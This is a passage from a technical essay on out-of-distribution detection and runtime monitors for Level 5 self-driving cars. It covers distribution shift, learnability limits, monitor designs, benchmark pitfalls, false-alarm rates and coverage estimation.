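The definition also depends on a tolerance. A runway detector draws a box round the runway, and engineers commonly count it as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because landing is safety-critical, so a box with an overlap of 0.6 is outside their model's scope but would be inside it under the usual rule. A driving team would have to set a tolerance for every output, and an error of half a metre matters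 much more for a pedestrian at the kerb than for a lorry on the horizon. Every software update also produces a different model with a different scope.

Another aviation paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), defines "out-of-model-scope" differently, as an input for which the model's internal representation lacks the features its answers have been shown to rely on. Software can check for those features without knowing the true answer. But a model may guess correctly without them or answer wrongly with them, so the two definitions do not cover the same inputs. An assessor who reads that a car "stays within its model scope" should ask which definition the company used.

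### Why the world does not come with a distribution

An ODD, whether limited or unlimited, is a set of conditions, while a distribution also gives each condition a probability. The claim that a Level 5 vehicle can drive everywhere doesn't supply those probabilities, so a developer can't keep the declared domain as a reference by saying that the vehicle's distribution is the distribution of the world.

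How often a vehicle meets a given condition depends first on where and when its fleet operates. Suppose two companies run identical cars designed for every road in the United States. One drives 95% of its miles in Arizona and 5% in Minnesota, and the other does the reverse. If snow covers the road on 20% of the Minnesota miles and none of the Arizona miles, the first fleet drives 1% of its miles on snow and the second drives 19%, although both have the same domain. Similarly, a fleet that works from noon to 10 p.m. will meet fewer drunk pedestrians than one that works until 4 a.m.

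The probabilities also depend on how the cars drive. A car that plans its routes to avoid difficult left turns will seldom face one, and other drivers will pull in front of a car more often if it leaves long gaps. A software update can therefore change what the fleet encounters, even if the roads and traffic stay the same.

The world also changes. Abrecht and colleagues note that many datasets had no electric scooters when these appeared on the streets, so detectors would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians. They also explain why a written domain always leaves something out. It can describe a junction's lanes, signs and lighting, but the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Two cameras on the same street will also record the same scene as different data.

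Developers also have good reason not to match real-world frequencies in their training data. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with terrible consequences can matter as much as a common one with mild consequences. Developers can allow for this by adding extra examples of severe cases to the training set. A child running into the road may then be much more common in the data than on real streets. Being typical of the training data therefore doesn't show that a situation is common, and a team that wants to know how often its cars will meet that situation has to estimate it separately.

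### Three kinds of distribution shift

Hodge and colleagues define the main kinds of distribution shift in terms of the input x, such as a camera image, and its correct label y, such as "cyclist".

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation of labels to inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. One example is a vision model that developers train on daytime images and then use at night. The images are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a cyclist is still "cyclist".

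In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels p(y) change, while examples of each label look as they did before, so p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a car sees a distant blur that a cyclist is three times as likely as a pedestrian to produce. The chance that the blur is a cyclist is 25% in a city with nine pedestrians for every cyclist, and 75% in a city with equal numbers of each. The best guess changes even though cyclists look the same in both cities. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for the arrival of a new class, such as the electric scooter. That is harder to correct, because adjusting the frequencies of a model's existing labels doesn't give it a category for scooters.

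In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same but the correct labels change. For example, if a country lowers the default speed limit on streets with lamp posts from 30 to 20 miles an hour without putting up new signs, the streets look the same but the correct speed is different. A monitor that checks only the camera images can't detect this, because p(x) has not changed.

A vehicle meant for many countries would meet this problem between countries as well as over time. Two junctions in different countries may look alike even though the law gives priority to different drivers at each. Developers can deal with much of this by adding the country to the model's inputs, so that the two junctions no longer count as the same x, but they can't do the same for laws that haven't been passed yet.

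Some distribution shifts take a vehicle with a limited ODD outside its domain. For example, a shuttle designed only for daylight leaves its domain at nightfall and stops. A Level 5 vehicle has to keep driving through nightfall, a different mix of traffic and a new traffic law, because they all occur inside its domain.

### When software cannot learn what is unfamiliar

A fixed training set does not guarantee that software can learn to recognise what is missing from it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when it can in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. In their set-up, the learner trains only on examples from a familiar distribution, then meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and has to flag the unfamiliar ones and classify the rest. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to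 the best possible error rate as the number of training examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Their broadest result puts no restriction on those pairs and assumes only that the permitted detectors do not all flag the same inputs. Under these conditions, OOD detection is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a grey smear in fog is sometimes a van, which is in the training set, and sometimes a piece of farm machinery, which isn't. If machinery accounts for 10% of such smears, accepting them all as familiar is wrong 10% of the time, and flagging them all is wrong 90% of the time. If machinery accounts for 90%, the figures are reversed. The training set contains only vans, so no amount of training data can show which policy is better.

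One might hope that the problem goes away when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that it need not. This second theorem makes three assumptions:

- For every input, at least one permitted detector would flag it.
- The class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, as neural networks of a fixed design generally do.
- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a detector may accept as familiar.

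Under these conditions OOD detection is still not learnable. A region of input space with no training examples could contain unfamiliar things or familiar things that the training data happened to miss, and the data alone are not enough to tell which.

Digital cameras produce only finitely many images, so the third assumption fails for them, and Fang and colleagues obtain positive results for finite inputs. In the simplest case, though, learnability requires a class of detectors that contains almost every possible function. The number of possible colour images with a million pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours has more than seven million digits, so a guarantee that depends on examples accumulating without limit is of little use to a test team.

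A better reply is that the theorems allow unfamiliar inputs to take forms that real ones never take. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) look for assumptions that make detection learnable. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even if the learner may use any detector and there is no fixed limit on how many examples it needs. But OOD detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates the two kinds of input. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, one can state in advance how many examples are enough. They obtain similar results when one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

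For driving, the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar images is plausible in some cases but not others. Pictures of an aircraft on a motorway may well be far from everything in the training set. But rain gets heavier by degrees, so if the training set stops at moderate rain, there is no gap between the last familiar image and the first unfamiliar one. A Level 4 developer can set a rain limit in the ODD and measure rain with a sensor instead of relying on a learned boundary. A Level 5 developer has to rely on the learned boundary or collect data in heavier rain.

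The theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions, so they do not prove that a particular detector will fail on a particular road. Fang and colleagues conclude from them that nobody should expect a single algorithm to work universally. An assessor should therefore ask what assumptions about unseen inputs a detector depends on. For a Level 5 vehicle, those assumptions have to be credible for every road in the region.

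### Low density depends on the coordinates

Many detectors estimate the probability density of the training data and flag any input where the density is low, assuming that such inputs are unusual. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even if the estimate is perfect, because density is probability per unit of some coordinate and so changes when the coordinate changes.

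Suppose the speeds of approaching vehicles, as a fraction x of some top speed, have density 2x between 0 and 1. The density is 0.2 at a tenth of the top speed and 1.8 at nine tenths. A detector that flags speeds with a density below 0.3 will flag every vehicle travelling at less than 15% of top speed, which is about 2% of the traffic.

Now suppose the engineers record kinetic energy instead. For vehicles of equal mass, energy is proportional to the square of speed, so as a fraction of the maximum it is y = x². The rule for changing coordinates divides the old density by the rate at which the new coordinate changes:

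p(y) = 2x ÷ (dy/dx) = 2x ÷ 2x = 1.

Whether a density-based detector treats a vehicle as out-of-distribution can depend on how the vehicle is measured. For example, a detector that measures length may flag an unusually long vehicle because the training distribution has low probability density at that length. If each length is replaced by its percentile in that distribution, the density becomes the same everywhere and the detector flags nothing, even though the vehicles are the same and each length can be calculated from its percentile, and vice versa.

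Le Lan and Dinh prove a more general result for continuous inputs. They assume that the density is positive throughout a convex space and that the change of coordinates is continuous and reversible. Then, for almost any ranking of inputs from usual to unusual, some choice of coordinates gives densities that follow that ranking. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary input and an odd one without changing the overall distribution.

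Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector, but they point out that engineers already make similar choices for other reasons. Manufacturers tune camera sensors for particular purposes, and software compresses, brightens and shrinks images before a model receives them. There is no reason to expect the resulting pixel values to put dangerous scenes in regions of low density.

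One remedy is to divide the density of familiar data by a second density for anomalies. A change of coordinates alters both by the same factor, which cancels. If anomalous speeds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio at speed x would be 2x whether the engineers recorded speed or energy. But someone has to supply the second density, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. For a Level 5 vehicle, the developers would be guessing about parts of the world they have not seen.

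Another remedy is to use probabilities of named categories, such as the share of vehicles traveling below 10 miles an hour, because these do not depend on coordinates. This works only after someone has chosen the categories, so the developers must again write a list of conditions, much like the description of a target operational domain.

### Is the training data a good enough reference?

An engineer may set most of these difficulties aside and define out-of-distribution relative to the training set, which is available even though the world's distribution may be unknowable. The team can fix the version of the training set, choose a similarity measure, and have the car slow down or stop whenever an input differs too much from the training data. This works as well for an unlimited domain as for a limited one, and it makes sense because models generally do better on inputs like those they learned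 from.

Guérin and colleagues tested this proposal by assuming a perfect detector, one that flags every input from outside the training distribution and nothing from inside it, and measuring how many of the model's mistakes it would catch. They ran the test with two network designs on 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Some collections contained new kinds of object, some contained altered versions of ordinary test images, and others contained images with small changes made deliberately to cause mistakes. The detector did best on new kinds of object, where it caught less than 93% of the mistakes in the median case. It did worse on the other two types, where it also rejected many correct answers.

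The percentages come from small pictures of everyday objects and house numbers, so they do not carry over to roads. They also depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, which probably made the perfect detector look better than it would in traffic. Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its model errs on 1% of the familiar scenes and half of the unfamiliar ones. The model then makes 99 mistakes on familiar scenes and 50 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would catch those 50, about a third of all the mistakes, and would also raise 50 alarms on scenes the model got right. As a company collects more data and fewer scenes are unfamiliar, a growing share of the remaining mistakes may well occur on familiar scenes, which the detector is supposed to accept.

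One of the networks in the experiments misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also notes that networks can make mistakes on their training data, and it evaluates monitors only by whether they reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error. This is convincing for scoring monitors on labelled data, where the errors can be counted, but less convincing as a complete answer for Level 5. A labelled test set is a sample, and a model's record on it is weak evidence about scenes unlike anything in the sample. When the car meets a new scene, the scene's similarity to past data is still useful because it shows whether the team's estimate of the model's competence there is supported by evidence.

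A Level 5 vehicle therefore needs its training data as a reference, but the data are not enough. Engineers also need to distinguish between unfamiliar scenes and scenes the car handles badly, because the two problems have different fixes. If the car fails on a sign that was missing from the data, the team should collect pictures of it. If the data already contained plenty of examples, more may not help, and the team should look at the model or how it was trained. Dario and colleagues recommend separate monitors for this reason. One uses only the inputs, which it compares with the training data, and another checks the model's internal signals and outputs for signs of error. If a single monitor draws on both, engineers cannot tell from an alarm whether the scene was strange or the model misread it.

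A requirement for a Level 5 sign reader could avoid the word "domain". It might define a sign as unfamiliar if the image differs from everything in a named version of the training set by more than a stated amount on a stated measure. It would separately define a reading as wrong if it would lead the car to break a traffic rule or miss a hazard. The Chinese sign would be unfamiliar until the company collected pictures of it for the training set, and the car might still read it wrongly for some time afterwards.

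## Choosing and testing a runtime monitor

To apply a requirement about unfamiliar or misread signs, a car needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during driving whether the system's inputs or outputs are trustworthy. Most monitors reduce each camera frame to a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A Level 5 car's operational design domain (ODD) has almost no limits to check, so the car depends mostly on monitors trained on data.

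### Inside the model or around it

Hodge and colleagues divide monitors into filters and wrappers. A filter is part of the model and uses signals the model already computes. This is efficient, but the filter's performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper is a second algorithm placed around the model. Developers can tailor it to a task, such as catching mistakes on familiar inputs, but it often suits only one model and needs extra computing time.

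An assessor wants a monitor that does not fail at the same time as the model. A wrapper does not guarantee this, because many wrappers read the model's internal signals. If the model has learned nothing that distinguishes a horse from a motorcycle, such a wrapper cannot distinguish them either. The labels are also used loosely. For example, Hodge and colleagues list the same confidence score as a filter in one place and as a wrapper in another.

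It is useful to compare runtime monitors by the data they check. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its "situation representation", the model's internal description of the scene. Two monitors that check different data are less likely to share a fault.

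### How the main monitors work

Suppose a network sorts road users into cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the car meets a loose horse.

The cheapest monitor uses the classifier's confidence. The network's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) ÷ the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for car, cyclist and pedestrian give a probability of about 94% for "car". The monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability falls below a threshold such as 70%, so its reference is the set of boundaries between known classes. A blurred figure halfway between a cyclist and a pedestrian would set it off, but the horse might not. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94% for "car", even though every raw score is very low.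 Some monitors instead use the largest logit, or an "energy" score based on the sum in the formula. These keep the information that softmax discards, but they still depend on features the network learned for separating cars from cyclists.

Another family measures distance in feature space. The layer before the logits turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. Engineers calculate the average features μ of each known class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. For a new image with features h, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

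d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

and the monitor raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away. The matrix makes a deviation count for less where deviations are common. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to d² for one and only 0.25 for the other. The reference is the training data as the model represents them. The monitor misses the horse if its features land among those of cyclists, which could easily happen if the network learned to recognise a cyclist as an upright shape above something long and narrow.

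Density monitors flag inputs where the training data have low density, and they can miss the horse because density depends on the choice of coordinates. Reconstruction monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar scenes should rebuild an unfamiliar one badly, so the monitor measures the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. Hodge and colleagues describe a driving monitor by Hussain and others that compares the current scene with its reconstruction to predict inconsistent driving. Like density monitors, reconstruction monitors use the training data as their reference, without the classifier's labels. They can also miss the horse, because an autoencoder may rebuild it quite well from textures and edges in its training images. Hodge and colleagues note that reconstruction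 error is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution.

An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately on the same task. The monitor measures how much their answers differ, and the calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

disagreement = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the individual answers.

Suppose two networks each give "cyclist" and "pedestrian" a probability of 50%. The average answer and each individual answer have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one network instead gives 99% to "cyclist" and the other gives 99% to "pedestrian", the average is still 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual answer has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. The monitor's reference is the range of models that fit the training data, so if all of them learned the same shortcut,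 they will all classify the horse as a cyclist and the monitor will raise no alarm. Running several networks also multiplies the computing load. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations adequate for verification and for low-criticality systems, but not for most safety-critical use at runtime.

A monitor can also ignore familiarity and check the planned path. Hodge and colleagues describe one by Stahl and Diermeyer, which tests the path against rules and against the positions other road users could reach. If a pedestrian stands 3 metres from the path and could move at 3 metres a second, the path fails the check if the car will go by in 2 seconds, because the pedestrian could cover 6 metres by then. It passes if the car will go by in 0.8 seconds, when the pedestrian could have covered only 2.4 metres. This kind of check is attractive for Level 5 because it relies on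 stated assumptions about movement. It needs no category for the horse as long as the sensors report that something is there. But it misses objects that the sensors or perception software fail to report, and it underestimates how far anything that moves faster than the rules assume could travel.

### The choice of unknowns

To measure a monitor's performance, a test team needs examples that count as unknown. For a Level 4 car, some of these can come from outside the ODD. A Level 5 car has no such boundary, so the team has to choose which examples count as unknown, and the measured performance depends heavily on that choice.

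Driving researchers define unknowns in several ways. In obstacle segmentation, software scores every pixel, and the unknowns are objects outside the classes it was trained on. Greer and Trivedi, whose work Hodge and colleagues summarise, use a vision-language model, which represents images and text in a common form. They group road images into clusters and flag images that belong to none. They can also describe the expected conditions in words, such as a clear, bright, open road, and flag images that don't match. With that description, a foggy street counts as unknown even if the car has driven thousands of miles in fog.

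Hodge and colleagues found only limited work on verifying such detectors in safety-critical domains, and they call for standard baselines and datasets. Researchers have tested detectors much more thoroughly on photographs and documents. The error rates from those tests do not carry over to a car, but the tests show how much a detector's score can change when only the unknown inputs change.

Two measures are common in these tests. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen familiar input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of unknowns that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, which is the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The name can mislead safety engineers because "false positive" here means a missed unknown, while Hodge and colleagues use it for a false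 alarm, so a written requirement should avoid the term.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unknowns from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The model that did best on other sets of unknowns had an average miss rate of 21.2% on those sets but 65.0% on the new one at the same false alarm rate, even with the best of 21 detectors chosen for each set. No combination of model and detector had a miss rate below 64.4% on the new set. Correcting mistakes in the choice of unknowns in 11 popular test sets also reduced the average miss rate, from 22.6% to 12.2%.

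A bad choice of unknown class can make a working monitor score worse than chance. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class, and got an AUROC of 0.326. But memos were in both the model's training data and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A driving team would make the same mistake if it treated mobility scooters as unknown but left a few hours of them in the training recordings.

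Balachandran also proposes a warning sign for this mistake. A simple classifier with access to the labels separates the supposed unknowns almost perfectly, while every detector without the labels does badly. In a controlled trial, checking for this pattern caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Across 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the check fired only once, on a pair that is intrinsically hard. The mistake therefore does not seem to be widespread in public benchmarks, but companies' private test sets have not been checked this way.

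Some developers tune a detector on sample unknowns before testing it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) argues that this can inflate the apparent gain, because the detector may learn to recognise one collection of images instead of novelty in general. The paper tests for this by tuning the detector on some collections and measuring it on another not used in tuning. For a car, this would mean holding out whole kinds of object and whole recording sites. Holding out a random tenth of the frames would not be enough, because the remaining frames would show the same objects on the same streets.

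A monitor's test results also depend on which images count as familiar. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared the softmax confidence score with GradNorm, another detector. The confidence score's miss rate was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when every ordinary test image counted as familiar, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images did. Both rankings are valid, because the first test measures how well a detector finds new kinds of image, while the second also measures how well it rejects images that the model gets wrong.

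### Do these methods answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these methods measure the wrong thing, and that better test sets and cleverer scores will not fix this. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A confidence score instead measures whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, and a feature distance measures whether the model's internal representation of the input is unusual. A classifier trained only to separate cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

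Their evidence covers most of the families above. They trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Across 14 larger models trained on ImageNet, confidence scores missed more than 60% of unknowns on average at a 5% false alarm rate. The scores also raised false alarms on ordinary photographs containing several objects, because more than one label was correct.

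With ensembles and related methods, disagreement between models shrinks as the training set grows. With infinite data the models would all agree, but unknown objects would still exist. When Li and colleagues gave one such method more data of the familiar kind, it got worse at detecting unknown objects. This is a problem for a company whose safety plan is to keep collecting miles, because the added data could weaken its monitor.

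In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik illustrate the problem with density using familiar values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown values drawn from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 and +2 as equally strange, although +2 is much more likely to be an unknown, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred on −10 almost always treats higher values as stranger, and its AUROC is 0.92. A more accurate model of familiar data can therefore be a worse detector. They defend the ratio of the two densities as the principled alternative, but that still requires a guess at how the unknowns are distributed.

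Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. Training a model to be uncertain on sample unknowns improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for unknowns that resembled the samples. A network that learned "unknown" from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where the unknowns differ each time.

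Balachandran's response largely supports this critique. In 19 settings without leaks, a classifier with access to labelled unknowns separated them well, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, while no detector without that access performed as well. The signals contained the necessary information, but the detectors could not identify which part of it mattered. Balachandran disagrees about the cause of some poor scores, attributing them to leaks, which are faults in the test that the team can remove.

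There are two better objections to the critique, though neither shows that a monitor can detect everything new. First, Li and colleagues call part of the error "irreducible", but they estimate it with a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unknown features. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, so the true irreducible error could be lower than their estimate. Second, Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is new. For that purpose, it makes sense to measure whether the model is unsure which label to assign. The critique remains strong where it matters most for Level 5, when the model confidently misclassifies a new object.

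Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a model to cope with altered conditions instead of flagging them, and design networks so that moderate changes in the image leave the answer unchanged. A Level 5 car should drive through drizzle at dusk, so a useful monitor must not raise an alarm over harmless changes in the image. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with a black ceiling. The ceiling is unfamiliar but irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

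### 1,800 false alarms an hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At the 5% false alarm rate in these benchmarks, a monitor that judges every frame separately would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before reporting anything, but errors tend to repeat because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If wet tarmac under a street lamp causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. Five false alarms in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if errors in different frames were independent, when the chance would be 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million.

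The table compares independent errors with an invented but plausible case in which a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. Both cases have a 5% false-alarm rate per frame. The figures count each unbroken run of alarms as one episode.

| Alarms in a row before the monitor reports | False episodes per hour, independent frames | False episodes per hour, correlated frames |
|---|---|---|
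| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 |
| 20 | Practically none | 24 |

When frames are correlated, the 1,800 alarms fall into 180 runs that last ten frames on average. About 66% of these runs (0.9⁴) last at least five frames, or 118 an hour. If the frames were independent, such a run would occur once every 94 hours. Waiting for 20 consecutive alarm frames still leaves 24 false episodes an hour, and a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 38 metres between the first and last of those frames.

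Waiting for several flagged frames in a row also makes a monitor miss more hazards. If it flags a real hazard in 90% of frames, and its misses are independent, it will flag all of any given five frames only 59% of the time. If it flags the hazard in 40% of frames, that falls to 1%. Correlation between frames can help, because a hazard that is flagged once will tend to be flagged again, but a hazard that is missed will also tend to stay missed.

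More elaborate ways of combining frames have the same weakness. Hodge and colleagues describe a method by Kaur and others that makes predictions over sliding windows of time and combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical test that in its textbook form assumes independent results. If each of five frames is strange enough to occur only 5% of the time in familiar driving, Fisher's method gives their combination a probability of about 0.09%. But if the five frames are practically copies of one another, the true figure is close to 5%, so an engineer who relied on the textbook formula would get more than fifty times as many false alarms as expected. Engineers can avoid this error by setting the threshold from long, unbroken recordings of ordinary driving, which already contain the correlation.

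Combining different monitors may work better than combining frames if the monitors fail for different reasons. Li and colleagues added a feature distance to a confidence score, which helped some models on one set of unknowns but showed no clear advantage on two others. Both scores came from the same network. A path check that uses radar is more likely to be independent of a camera classifier, though heavy spray could still affect both sensors.

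False alarms matter for safety as well as comfort. If a car meets two real unknown hazards an hour and catches 90% of them, but also raises 118 false alarms an hour, only about 1.5% of its alarms are genuine. Nearly all of its responses to alarms will be unnecessary. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it. They still put a low miss rate ahead of a high AUROC, which averages over thresholds that no one would use on a road.

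### The monitor's own domain

A monitor has limits too, but it should work in conditions where the model does not. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) give an uncertainty estimator, a component that predicts how far a model's answer may be wrong, its own ODD. They say this ODD is often larger than the model's. Suppose a model's domain includes rain up to 10 mm an hour and its monitor's includes rain up to 30 mm. At 15 mm, the monitor is still within its limits and can report that the model is outside its own.

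Engineers can define the monitor's domain in two ways. They set limits on conditions such as lighting or the type of traffic, and they also collect scenarios that are clearly inside the domain, clearly outside it or on the border. If a scenario falls on the wrong side of the limits, either the limits or the scenario's classification is wrong.

This arrangement can't be used if the model's declared domain is the whole world, because nothing is wider than that. The monitor can still have a wider domain in the few conditions that SAE International's definition excludes, such as floods and white-outs. Everywhere else, the natural alternative is a monitor whose domain is wider than what the model has learned.

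That region has no written boundary, so developers have to create one by withholding data. They could train a version of the driving model without any recordings of horses and see whether the monitor reacts to horses. Balachandran ran this kind of test on documents by training 20 models, five for each of four classes withheld one at a time. But no company would sell the version trained without horses, and once those recordings go back into the training set, the experiment is no longer direct evidence about the product. It is weaker but still useful evidence that the company's method of building monitors can catch a missing category.

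Vision-language models seem promising as monitors because they have learned from far more varied images than a driving model has, and one may well handle a wider range of road scenes than the model it monitors. Hodge and colleagues cite an earlier result in which one such model, CLIP, detected unknowns similar to the familiar classes with over 90% accuracy, using only the names of the unknown classes. On the road, though, someone would have to supply those names. Hodge and colleagues also warn that a model trained on vast collections from many sources may already have been trained on the examples in a test of unknowns, in which case a good score could reflect only that earlier exposure. They add that slight noise or minor changes of domain can severely reduce the accuracy of such models.

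If a second learned monitor checks the first, the second also needs checking. The last check in the chain has to be one whose assumptions engineers can write down, such as a path check with stated maximum speeds or a test that a camera lens is clean. These checks don't cover the whole world either, but an assessor can read their assumptions and look for cases where they fail.

### A requirement for an obstacle monitor

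Hodge and colleagues recommend requirements with measurable rates, such as "X% at Y%", rather than "a robust OOD detector". Sicking and colleagues write each criterion as a description of the data, a measure of quality and a threshold. The requirement below follows both suggestions for a monitor that looks for unfamiliar obstacles. It uses the training data as its reference because the declared domain is unlimited. The figures are invented, and a real team would have to derive its own from the harm that a missed obstacle or a false alarm could cause.

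1. The monitor shall raise an alarm when an object at least 30 cm high lies in the car's planned path and belongs to a kind absent from the named version of the training data.
2. A team independent of the developers shall choose 40 kinds of object and keep the list secret until the test. It shall search the data used to train or tune the driving model and the monitor, and reject any kind that it finds there. If it can't search the data behind a component, it shall report that the objects may be familiar to that component.
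3. The team shall stage 50 encounters with each kind of object, by day and by night, at sites absent from the training data. The monitor shall raise an alarm at least 3 seconds before the car would reach the object in at least 1,900 of the 2,000 encounters, and in at least 45 of the 50 for every kind.
4. In 1,000 hours of unbroken ordinary driving, spread across the region's road types and seasons, the monitor shall raise no more than 100 false alarms. Alarms less than 2 seconds apart count as one. No road type shall average more than one false alarm every 2 hours.
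5. The developers shall use the same threshold, and the same rule for combining frames, in clauses 3 and 4.
6. The monitor shall process each frame within 100 milliseconds in the worst case, on the computer fitted to the car.
7. After any change to the driving model, the monitor or the cameras, the developers shall not rely on these results until the independent team has repeated the test with new kinds of object.

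## Estimating how much of the world the evidence covers

Passing a test on 40 secret kinds of object shows how a monitor reacts to those 40. An assessor also needs to know how often the vehicle will meet something that was in neither its training data nor its tests. That depends on coverage, the share of what the vehicle will meet that the evidence already represents.

### Counting combinations

For a vehicle with a limited operational design domain (ODD), engineers usually express coverage as a fraction. They divide the domain into attributes such as road type, rain and light, give each attribute a few values, and count how many of the possible combinations appear in their recordings or tests. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. A team can settle for covering every pair of values instead. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes and 25 pairs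 of values for each choice, so there are 1,125 pairs, and a single test covers 45 of them. But tests that cover every pair may still miss a combination of three values, such as low sun, wet tarmac and a white lorry.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) applies this kind of count to 113,767 segments of simulated driving. The segments covered 26% of the classes in the full scheme and left 3,702 empty, which implies about 5,000 in total. In a simpler analysis with four yes-or-no features, four of the sixteen possible combinations accounted for 95% of the segments, so more driving of the same kind would add mostly repeats. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the segments.

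Many teams also keep a database of recorded events, sorted by scenario type, from which engineers can build tests. The team then has to ask both whether the database covers the domain and whether the tests cover the database. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) surveys the available measures and finds definitions of coverage that include no way to calculate it. The paper favors counting types of scenario instead of concrete scenarios, which makes sense because a concrete scenario has exact speeds and distances that hardly ever repeat.

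Sorting recordings into types by hand is slow. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a small model that estimates coverage from signals the car's own software already computes. Its developers trained it to imitate a large vision-language model and tested it on 90,000 real driving scenes from the American company Nuro. The model reduces the work of counting, but it can only count types that its labels include. Testing the known types is also a large job. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* finds that validation would require about ten times as many scenarios as a team could simulate.

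All of these fractions need a complete list of classes as the denominator, and a Level 5 claim doesn't include one. A developer can write a list for the target operational domain, but omitting classes it has no recordings of would raise the fraction. Suppose a team has recordings of 900 of the 1,000 classes on its list. If an engineer adds 200 classes that the team has no recordings of, coverage falls from 90% to 75% although the evidence is the same.

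Coverage can instead mean the probability that the next event a car encounters is of a type already in the evidence. This probability can be close to 100% even if there are infinitely many types, as long as the missing types are rare enough in total.

### Probabilities written in advance

In one current method, engineers write down how likely each class is. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why test results need to be weighted by these likelihoods. He imagines software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. The right figure for Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, is 90.7%. Testers would have the same problem with a car that drives better on clear roads than on snowy ones.

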